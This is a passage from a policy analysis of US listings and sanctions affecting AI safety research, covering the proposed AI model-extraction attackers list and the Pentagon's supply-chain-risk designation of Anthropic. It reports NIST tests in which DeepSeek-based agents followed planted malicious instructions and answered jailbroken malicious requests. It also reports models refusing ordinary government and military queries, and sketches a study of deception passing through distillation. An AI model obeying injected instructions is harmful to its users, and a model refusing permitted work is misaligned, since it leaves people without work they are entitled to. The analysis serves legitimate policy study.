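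Downloads could be more useful for studying the effect of a listing. Researchers could count new models built on Zhipu's and BAAI's releases before and after early 2025, and compare them with new models built on Qwen. A fall after the listings would suggest that developers had become wary, but a popular new release could attract enough users to hide the loss of others. Zhipu continued to publish after its listing, and released the weights of one such popular model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. BAAI's own download figure can't show whether downloads slowed, because it is a running total.

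Decisions made in China may soon reduce access to Chinese models more than any American list. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and "world-leading" language models could face limits on use abroad. American chip controls may delay other releases. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes a US rule, in force since 19 November, on overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu's next flagship was already late, and one source told Reuters that the rule could delay it until 2027 or later. If safety papers use fewer new Chinese models in 2027, a listing will be only one possible cause.

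### Security risks and access for research

TechRepublic reports that in NIST's tests, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on American reference models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a known jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results apply only to the versions tested.

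CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the July letter, reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The House report warns that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss.

These findings are good reasons to keep a model out of a government network or a hospital's records system, but much weaker reasons to keep it from a safety researcher, who may be looking for the weaknesses that worry officials. A laboratory can remove most of the danger to its own systems by running the weights on computers with no internet connection and no confidential data. It still has to inspect the software that comes with the weights. TechRepublic describes a flaw in a widely used model-loading library that could let a malicious configuration file run code on the user's computer.

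Research access carries some risk to the public. A fine-tuned version of a model may be more dangerous than the original, and a published method for defeating the model's safety training can help criminals who already have the weights. But removing the model from American laboratories would not take it away from those criminals and would leave fewer people looking for defences.

Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, warned that adding more AI companies to the Entity List could chill research and academic partnerships, especially where officials gave vague reasons. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, offered no data on lost projects. He proposed clear exceptions for academic work, non-commercial research and open-source development under defined safeguards. For open-weight models, an exception could cover downloading and testing on isolated computers,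 publishing the results, and answering the developer's questions about a flaw. Permission to answer questions would help most if the developer were an SDN, because a researcher can already publish a warning but may not be free to help the developer act on it.

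## The proposed US public list of AI model extraction attackers

US officials have accused several Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Bills in both houses of Congress would have the government publish the culprits' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". By early December 2026 neither bill was law and no such list existed, so claims about what it would deter are forecasts. The bills address AI development in general, but their definitions are broad enough to cover some AI safety experiments.

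### Accusations before any list

Companies and officials started naming suspects before there was a law. Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026. In April, The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the accused companies that the House bill might target. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently begun sharing information to detect model extraction. Also in April, the Trump administration promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026).

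In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. The agencies described the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

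The accusers describe campaigns much larger than a researcher's experiment. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the campaigns use hundreds of disposable or resold accounts and false identities to get around geographic restrictions, and send thousands or even millions of prompts. Yeni Şafak reports that, according to the House committee report of November 2026, federal investigations found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. These findings offer some support from outside the companies whose models were copied, although the investigators may have relied on those companies' records.

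The September advisory was close to a designation list, since three agencies publicly named companies as wrongdoers. But it named only companies and carried no legal penalty. Under the bills, the government would keep an ongoing register that could include individuals, and the same findings could lead to sanctions.

### What the House bill treats as an attack

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved it unanimously. The clauses discussed here are from the April version unless otherwise noted.

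The bill protects only closed-source models that belong to a US person. The owner must keep the weights and other key information private, govern use by terms of service or a contract, and give access only through an interface that the owner controls. The bill therefore does not cover distillation of open-weight models, whoever made them. It does cover any kind of model trained on a protected model's outputs, so releasing the new model openly is no defence.

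A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another AI model, if the querying also meets any one of three conditions:

- It gets around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms of use that specifically prohibit using the outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

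Because one condition is enough, a person who uses her real name, pays the normal price and bypasses no safeguard can still commit an attack by breaking the terms of service. There is no minimum number of queries, and the new model need not compete with the original or do any harm. A provider could also widen the offence by changing its terms. If it banned all training on outputs, an experiment that was acceptable one week could count as an attack the next.

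Officials may infer the purpose of the querying from "the totality of circumstances", including the volume and timing of queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development timeline. This approach makes sense for a company that hides what it is doing, but safety testing can look much like extraction. A team that checks whether a model lies under pressure may send thousands of similar prompts about one behaviour from several accounts, perhaps just before its own laboratory releases a model.

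The inference covers only purpose, so officials would still have to find that the team had met one of the three conditions, which might not be difficult. For example, if a provider suspends a tester for sending harmful prompts and she opens a second account to finish her work, she has bypassed an access control. If officials then infer from her query pattern that she was training a model, they could call the work an attack even though she trained nothing. The bill gives her no chance to rebut the inference.

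Under the bill, training is not an attack if it complies with the provider's terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express authorisation. The sponsors also included a statement that authorised training is a legitimate research method with an important role in AI research. The bill therefore protects researchers who have permission, but the companies they study decide who gets it, and might be slow to authorise experiments that could embarrass them.

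### Who could be listed

The list would name "entities of concern". The term covers foreign persons located in China or Russia, or controlled from there, and the secretary of state could add some other countries. It also covers any foreign person who is conducting or attempting a model extraction attack on an American-owned closed model. A researcher in Paris or Tokyo with no connection to China could qualify just by attempting such an attack.

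Americans cannot be listed, because the list covers only foreign persons, defined as anyone who is not a "United States person". The April version does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a French visitor at Stanford or a Chinese doctoral student at MIT could be listed. Because Americans are excluded, an American and a German who run an experiment together could face different consequences, and they might respond by having the American send all the queries.

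A separate provision, on "fraudulent account network providers", could affect people who collaborate with Chinese colleagues. Such a provider is a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts through which entities of concern use closed models that location restrictions would otherwise block. The definition does not require payment or any plan to train a model, so it could cover a European laboratory that shared its account with a co-author in Beijing for a joint safety test, although the sponsors presumably had commercial resellers in mind. An exception protects services that help people reach the internet for free expression, such as tools that disguise a user's location, but it does not cover account sharing.

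### From assessment to sanctions

Within 180 days of enactment, the State Department and the agencies that handle export policy would have to determine who had carried out attacks or supplied accounts. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress within 210 days of enactment, update the report each year for three years, and keep looking for new attacks. It would also set up a confidential channel for model owners to report suspects.

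The State Department would then publish the names of individuals and entities found to have "conducted or directed" attacks in the past year. Account suppliers would not be on this public list, but they could face the sanctions. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due on 30 June and could lead to someone being listed for an experiment from the autumn of 2026, before the law existed.

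The list itself would not prohibit dealings with the people on it, and the legal penalties would come from two other provisions. One requires the committee that runs the Entity List to vote on adding attackers, account suppliers and affiliates in which they own at least half. The vote is due by day 210 and is required only for those identified after the first assessment. If that assessment took the full 180 days, the mandatory vote would cover only 30 days of new findings. The committee could still list the earlier attackers under its existing powers.

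The other provision would let the president freeze the American assets of anyone identified in the assessments and prohibit transactions in their property, which is essentially what an SDN listing does. The power would come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so that law's exemption for informational materials would presumably apply. The bill adds exceptions for food, medicine, humanitarian aid and intelligence work, but none for research.

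In June, Huizenga drafted an almost identical text, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which instead makes the Commerce Department responsible for the assessment and the list. Senators Bill Hagerty, Andy Kim, Tim Scott and Catherine Cortez Masto sponsored a stricter version, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or BLADE Act.

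| Provision | H.R. 8283, April | June amendment | BLADE Act (S. 5252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the list | State Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, through BIS |
| Time online | Up to five years | Up to five years | No limit given |
| Entity List | Committee must vote | Committee must vote | BIS must add every identified entity and its majority-owned subsidiaries |
| Asset blocking | President may impose it | President may impose it | President must impose it, unless he issues a waiver |
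| "United States person" | Not defined | Not defined | Includes anyone located in the United States |
| Notice, appeal or removal | None | None | None |

The Senate's definition would protect the French visitor at Stanford, but only while she stayed in the United States. The BLADE Act otherwise leaves much less room for judgement. Once officials had identified a person as an attacker, sanctions would follow automatically unless the president certified to Congress that a waiver served the national interest. A waiver would lift the sanctions but leave the person's name on the public list.

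### No notice, appeal or removal

None of the three versions requires officials to warn people before publishing their names, show them the evidence or hear their side, and none creates an appeal or a way to ask for removal. An organisation on the Entity List can at least ask the committee in writing to remove it, but someone only on the attackers list would have no equivalent. They could try suing the agency under general administrative law, as some companies on the 1260H list have done, but a doctoral student in Europe probably couldn't afford to.

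The five-year limit does not clearly help people on the list. Officials would publish "such list" for up to five years, which could mean that each name comes off after five years or that the whole website closes then. The list is also supposed to show attacks from "the past year", so a person could argue that her name should come off after twelve months without another attack, but the bill assigns no official to consider that argument.

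The bill requires the Commerce Department to consult companies that have suffered attacks, academic experts, industry forums and others during its assessment. The academics could warn that a proposed detection method would flag ordinary safety testing. But the consultation is meant to help recognise attackers and improve defences, and the bill does not require anyone to ask suspected attackers to explain their activity.

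### A doctoral student's distillation experiment

Suppose a doctoral student in Germany wants to know whether deceptive behaviour passes from one model to another through distillation. She opens an account in her own name with an American provider and sends its closed model 20,000 questions about situations where lying would be advantageous. She trains a small open-weight model on the answers, tests whether it has become more deceptive, and publishes everything. The provider's terms prohibit using outputs to train any other model, and she has not asked for an exception.

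| Element of H.R. 8283 | The student's case | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-source model with a US owner | The provider is American and keeps the weights private | Yes |
| Foreign person | She is a German citizen working in Germany | Yes |
| Entity of concern | The attack itself would qualify her | Probably |
| Extraction of capabilities | She transfers a pattern of behaviour | Probably |
| Purpose of training another model | Her paper describes the training | Yes |
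| Evaded controls or false credentials | She used an ordinary account under her own name | Probably not |
| Breach of terms that ban training on outputs | The terms prohibit what she did | Yes |
| Authorisation or permitted exception | She has neither | No |

She therefore probably fits the definition of an attacker, though her lawyer could dispute this on two grounds. The bill does not define "capabilities", and a tendency to deceive may not be one. The clause for people outside China and Russia applies to someone who "is conducting" or attempting an attack, so it might not cover a finished experiment. But the assessment explicitly covers past attacks, and officials could reply that Congress probably did not intend to exclude attackers who had stopped.

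The exact wording of the provider's terms matters more than either argument. If the terms prohibited only the training of competing models, training a small research model might not break them, and then she would not have committed an attack. Two students could therefore run the same experiment on different companies' models, and only one would risk being listed.

Officials worried about Moonshot would probably never look for a researcher who used distillation in a small project and published a paper on it. According to The Straits Times, companies tolerate distillation for smaller, less advanced systems. But the bill doesn't exempt small cases, so the State Department would have to list her if the provider reported her and the assessment identified her. She might worry about being listed more than the odds justify, because her name and method would be in the paper.

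The consequences could extend to other people, because the list covers those who "directed" an attack, which might include the supervisor who suggested the experiment. If the researcher used her university's account and computers, officials would have to decide whether the university had conducted the attack too. The BLADE Act would make that decision much more serious, because it would require BIS to put an identified university on the Entity List and the president to block its American assets.

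If the president blocked the student's own assets and the Treasury put her on the SDN list, NeurIPS would refuse her papers under its current policy. American colleagues might need a licence to co-author papers with her. Even a small chance of this could lead her to study two open-weight models instead. That is lawful, and often scientifically better because she can inspect the internals of both, but she would not learn whether the most capable closed models pass on deceptive behaviour in the same way.

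### The case for a list

The bills' supporters argue that distillation lets competitors obtain the results of American research without paying for it. Representative Pat Harrigan, who sponsored a separate distillation bill, told Johnson that China can stay six to 12 months behind American companies while spending 5% to 10% as much. He fears that if American companies run short of money, competitors could use the money they saved to overtake them. Harrigan gave no source for the percentages, and the cost of distilling a model depends on how much of its ability the copier wants.

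Some of the arguments concern safety. Harrigan's co-sponsor, George Whitesides, said every month that the United States stays ahead is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) also supports H.R. 8283 and Entity List sanctions as a way to gain time for safer development. The extra time helps only if American companies use it for safety work, which none of the bills requires. Huizenga pointed to the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which he does not want China to acquire.

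Another worry is that a copied model may keep the original's abilities but lose its safety training. This is a good reason to act against large-scale copying, but also to protect the German student, whose experiment could help show which behaviours survive distillation. If the law discouraged such work, policymakers would know less about this danger.

Maldonado argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, that existing computer fraud and trade secrets laws probably cannot stop coordinated extraction with state support. Adding a large developer to the Entity List would at least threaten its access to American chips, though this would matter less to companies that already have trouble buying them.

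These arguments are strongest against companies that use false identities to copy models on a large scale. They give almost no reason to list a student in an allied country who used her own name, so Congress could narrow the definition without giving up much of what supporters want.

### Proposed amendments

Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but wants four changes. The most important one for researchers would stop federal sanctions from depending on companies' terms of service, which vary between providers, change often and prohibit some harmless conduct. She would instead require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities.

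That definition would exclude the German student, because she committed no fraud, but it would help a student in Beijing much less. If the provider does not serve China, the Beijing student might have to use a false location or a resold account to run the same experiment, which could satisfy both parts of the narrower test. The new definition might also miss a large company that copied a model through a properly registered foreign subsidiary. Supporters of the present wording could reasonably ask for another way to cover that company, such as a high threshold for the number of queries. A threshold would need to count linked accounts together, or copiers would divide their queries among more accounts.

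Maldonado also wants a public summary of the evidence for each name. She expects designations to rely on what AI companies report, without independent verification. The companies have good records of who used their models, but they gain when the government sanctions a competitor. A summary would let outsiders check for obvious errors and help a listed person respond.

The bill's confidentiality clause would make such a summary difficult to write. When officials publish the list, they may not disclose confidential information from a model's owner without the owner's express permission. The best evidence will often be the owner's account records and query logs, so the owner could prevent the public from seeing the reasons for its accusation. An amendment that required a summary but left this clause unchanged might produce only a sentence or two for each name.

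Congress could instead let officials use a company's information to list someone only if the company allows them to publish a limited summary of it. The summary could give the dates, the approximate number of queries, which condition for listing the person met and whether false identities were involved, without revealing how the company detects attacks. Officials could also show the listed person more than they publish, since the clause restricts only what they disclose when they publish the list.

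The third change is a set of safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. These would protect researchers from more of the bill's problems than a narrower definition alone would, including mistaken inferences from query patterns. They would need conditions, because a company could describe a copying campaign as research or pay a university to run it. A safe harbour might require researchers to use their real identities, keep the number of queries in proportion to the study, and publish their methods. The student in Beijing could not use her real identity unless providers offered her lawful access, perhaps through a supervised research programme.

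A safe harbour also would not change the student's contract with the provider. The provider could still close her account or sue her, which might prevent her from finishing the study. Providers would have to permit the research in their terms to avoid this.

The last objection concerns the government's own conduct. Maldonado reports that the Defense Department wants models without usage limits that could restrict lawful military uses, and that commercial models refuse up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries. She thinks this creates pressure to train around the refusals, and wants Congress to explain how the government's distillation of lawfully acquired models differs from the conduct it would punish. This objection matters less to the student, but it could affect whether allied governments accept the list as fair. Johnson notes that American AI companies also face lawsuits from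 media organisations and artists who say the companies trained models on their work without permission.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, from Harrigan and Whitesides, would require NIST to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models, then develop voluntary standards for preventing attacks. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) reports a deadline of 180 days for this work. NIST's director could also designate people or organisations as entities of concern, so this bill might create another set of official names. But it would mainly produce technical advice, and a careful definition from NIST could help Congress fix the one in H.R. 8283.

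### What entered the defence bill

Congress often attaches smaller measures to the annual defence bill because it passes every year. Huizenga's June amendment was probably meant for the fiscal 2027 version, which the House passed in July, but it is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version over spending and the conflict with Iran, and staff began negotiating a compromise in September, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

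In November, lawmakers circulated revised language from the BLADE Act for the compromise, along with language from three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to include those three bills, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Tim Scott, a sponsor of the BLADE Act, was the last to approve them.

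Eastland names the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts as the measures leaders had agreed to include. This suggests that the BLADE Act had been left out, though negotiators had not released the final text. If the extraction bills do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both houses. The idea could still have support there, since two of the BLADE Act's four sponsors are Democrats.

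### Forecasts of deterrence

The accusations of 2026 provide a little evidence about what naming can do without sanctions. Zhou writes that in October, eight months after its first disclosure, Anthropic was still reporting industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models, so publicity alone had apparently not stopped the practice. But publicity may have reduced the number of attempts, and some may have come from companies that nobody had named. A list backed by asset blocking could also have a stronger effect than a company's accusation.

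Anthropic responded with technical defences. One, called "preserved thinking", prevents users from changing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. Such defences don't require anyone to be found guilty, but they can obstruct research. Some safety tests rewrite a model's earlier answers to see how it continues, and these would need an exemption.

There is even less evidence about the effect on safety researchers, because the list does not exist yet. If Congress creates it, American researchers would be a useful comparison group, because the list would exclude Americans. Researchers could count safety papers that involve training models on closed models' outputs, before and after the law, and compare the change among authors in Europe and Asia with the change among authors in the United States. The comparison would miss some of the effect if American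 researchers also became cautious, for instance because they had a foreign co-author.

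## Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk

The extraction bills would let officials list only foreigners. In early 2026 the Pentagon used an older power to designate an American company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The dispute directly concerns AI safety because Anthropic defended the limits partly by saying that its models were not reliable enough for the restricted uses. However, most of the evidence of deterrence is about government contractors, and very little is about safety researchers.

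### The dispute over two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the designation. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

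In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

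In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services. The same month, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

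### What the government barred

President Trump announced on social media the next day that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have covered a university with one Pentagon contract that bought Claude subscriptions for an unrelated department. The formal designations Hegseth signed on 3 March were narrower.

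| Measure | What it barred | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Permanent injunction against carrying it out |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Any business with Anthropic by the military's contractors, suppliers and partners | Permanent injunction against carrying it out |
| Designation under section 3252 | Supplying Claude, directly or as a subcontractor, for national security systems | Vacated |
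| Designation under section 4713 | Use of Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Many agencies acted before any formal designation existed. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform on the day of Trump's post. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. This is the clearest case in the court record of projects stopping, but it is not evidence of a chilling effect because the teams were following an order.

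### The two statutes

Congress passed the first law, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could tamper with military computer systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

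The second law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a covered product. Hegseth found that Claude posed a significant risk, that removing it was necessary and that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available. He also found an urgent national security interest, which allowed him to exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections.

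Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. On 9 March it sued in California over the section 3252 designation and the two directives, and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over the section 4713 designation.

### The government's case

The Pentagon argued that it could not rely in combat on a supplier that kept a say in lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Officials feared that Anthropic might train its moral and policy judgments into a future version of Claude without telling them. They said testing might miss the change because nobody can fully inspect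 how a large model reaches its answers.

Defenders of the designation could point to 2025, when the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the designation on similar grounds. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that national security claims should not end judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

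The government also denied punishing speech. It argued that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without Anthropic being designated, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have reached the same view of the risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. They added that officials would hardly have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements if those statements had been the problem.

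### Anthropic's case and the California judgment

Anthropic staff answered the technical argument in sworn statements, saying that once a model is running on a Pentagon system, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this, and by the summer it had stopped relying on its earlier claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. The CDC had been using a commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals.

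Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she found that the measures would "cripple" the company and that the record supported an inference that it was punished for criticising the government in the press. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

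On 27 August the judge entered final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the measures were retaliation for protected speech, that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand, and that openly refusing contract terms was not sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She rejected the company's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

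Lin's finding of retaliation drew heavily on the Pentagon's own documents. In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He wrote the memorandum on the Monday after Hegseth's Friday announcement. The regulations had assigned the risk assessment to a different official. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin took the continuing talks as a sign that officials objected to the publicity more than to the contract terms. Her reading is fair, but a department might also negotiate with a supplier it distrusts because it has no good replacement yet.

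The Pentagon could still choose another supplier. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that Lin made the injunction permanent and refused the government even a short stay. National Law Review's later analysis, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, reports no further action in the California case.

### The D.C. Circuit

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are. Judge Gregory Katsas said, "It might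 not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the designation on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports their view that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so officials could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude would "fail to engage". They rejected the free speech claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. They also found no breach of due process, since the Pentagon had promptly told the company its reasons and let it contest them.

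Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat.

The difference between the statutes explains much of the split, because section 4713 does not require an adversary, but it doesn't explain why the judges disagreed about motive. They may have disagreed partly because Lin was also judging the two social media directives, including a ban on private business that the government conceded had no legal basis. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower decision about what the Pentagon and its contractors could use for Pentagon work, which looks much more like an ordinary choice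 of supplier.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" could affect AI safety practice well beyond Anthropic. According to the National Law Review, the judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulated its design and operation, whatever the company's motive. Developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests. Officials would still have to make the other findings required for a designation, but a developer that wants federal work now has a reason to build fewer refusals into the version it sells to the government, or to ask officials before adding them.

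Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expected the full court to grant it because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

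### The chilling argument in court

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies, probably much the same group, told Lin that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could be catastrophically misused. This argument is the part of the case closest to safety research. The signatories know their profession well, but in the passages Lin quoted, they make a prediction and do not identify anyone who had withdrawn a paper or declined to speak.

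Civil liberties groups focused on retaliation. The digital rights group EFF, which filed jointly with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and others, argued that designing a language model involves expressive choices, so forcing a company to remove its guardrails compels speech. EFF also cited research on people who fall silent under surveillance. That research supports Anthropic's worry about how the government might use Claude, but it is weak evidence of how a designation affects companies and their staff. In June, EFF added that the sanctions were a warning to other companies to follow the government's wishes or face the same treatment.

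The trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members who did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. Their members feared the government could treat them the same way without any findings or procedure. These groups represent companies with money at stake, and the passages Lin quoted give no names or totals.

Lin accepted the argument that the measures chilled speech, which was fairly easy to establish under the legal test. Anthropic had to show that the measures would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and the government didn't dispute that they would. Because the test depends on how a reasonable person would react, Lin did not need to find anyone who had stopped speaking. She cited the employees' and trade associations' briefs in support, and later relied on the continuing chill as one reason for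 a permanent injunction.

The argument made little difference in the D.C. Circuit. The majority decided that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, which ruled out retaliation regardless of how frightened other companies were. As a result, neither court measured how much speech the designation had stopped.

### Contractors that reconsidered Anthropic

The evidence that businesses changed their plans is stronger. Before the March injunction, defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt".

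These facts come from Anthropic's own executives, who had an incentive to stress the damage, although the government did not dispute the accounts of contractors' reactions. They also cover different kinds of behaviour. The partner serving the Food and Drug Administration was arguably following Trump's order to all agencies, even though the FDA has no defence role. A bank with no federal business that dropped Claude would be a much clearer case of over-compliance, but the court's order does not specify how many of the worried customers had no federal business, or how many left.

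Law firms probably added to the caution. Several sent clients alerts that described the measures as potentially far-reaching and suggested that defence contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. The advice was sensible while Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity stood, because the Pentagon could decline to renew a contract without giving a reason.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. In response, the government cited April and June news reports that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave these little weight because the injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then. Total revenue is also a poor measure of the harm, since a company can grow quickly while losing one group of customers.

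The September ruling has brought back some of the uncertainty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors using Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins its challenge. The designation does not apply to a contractor's purely commercial work. But a firm that must certify that its Pentagon projects do not use Claude may find it cheaper to remove Claude everywhere than to prove that it keeps the two kinds of work separate.

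It would also be hard to separate the designation's effect from that of later events. According to EFF, the administration went on to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company responded by shutting both down altogether. A customer that changed suppliers that summer might have been reacting to these events rather than to the designation.

### Usage limits at other laboratories

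The designation might have frightened other developers into relaxing their own limits on military use. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater".

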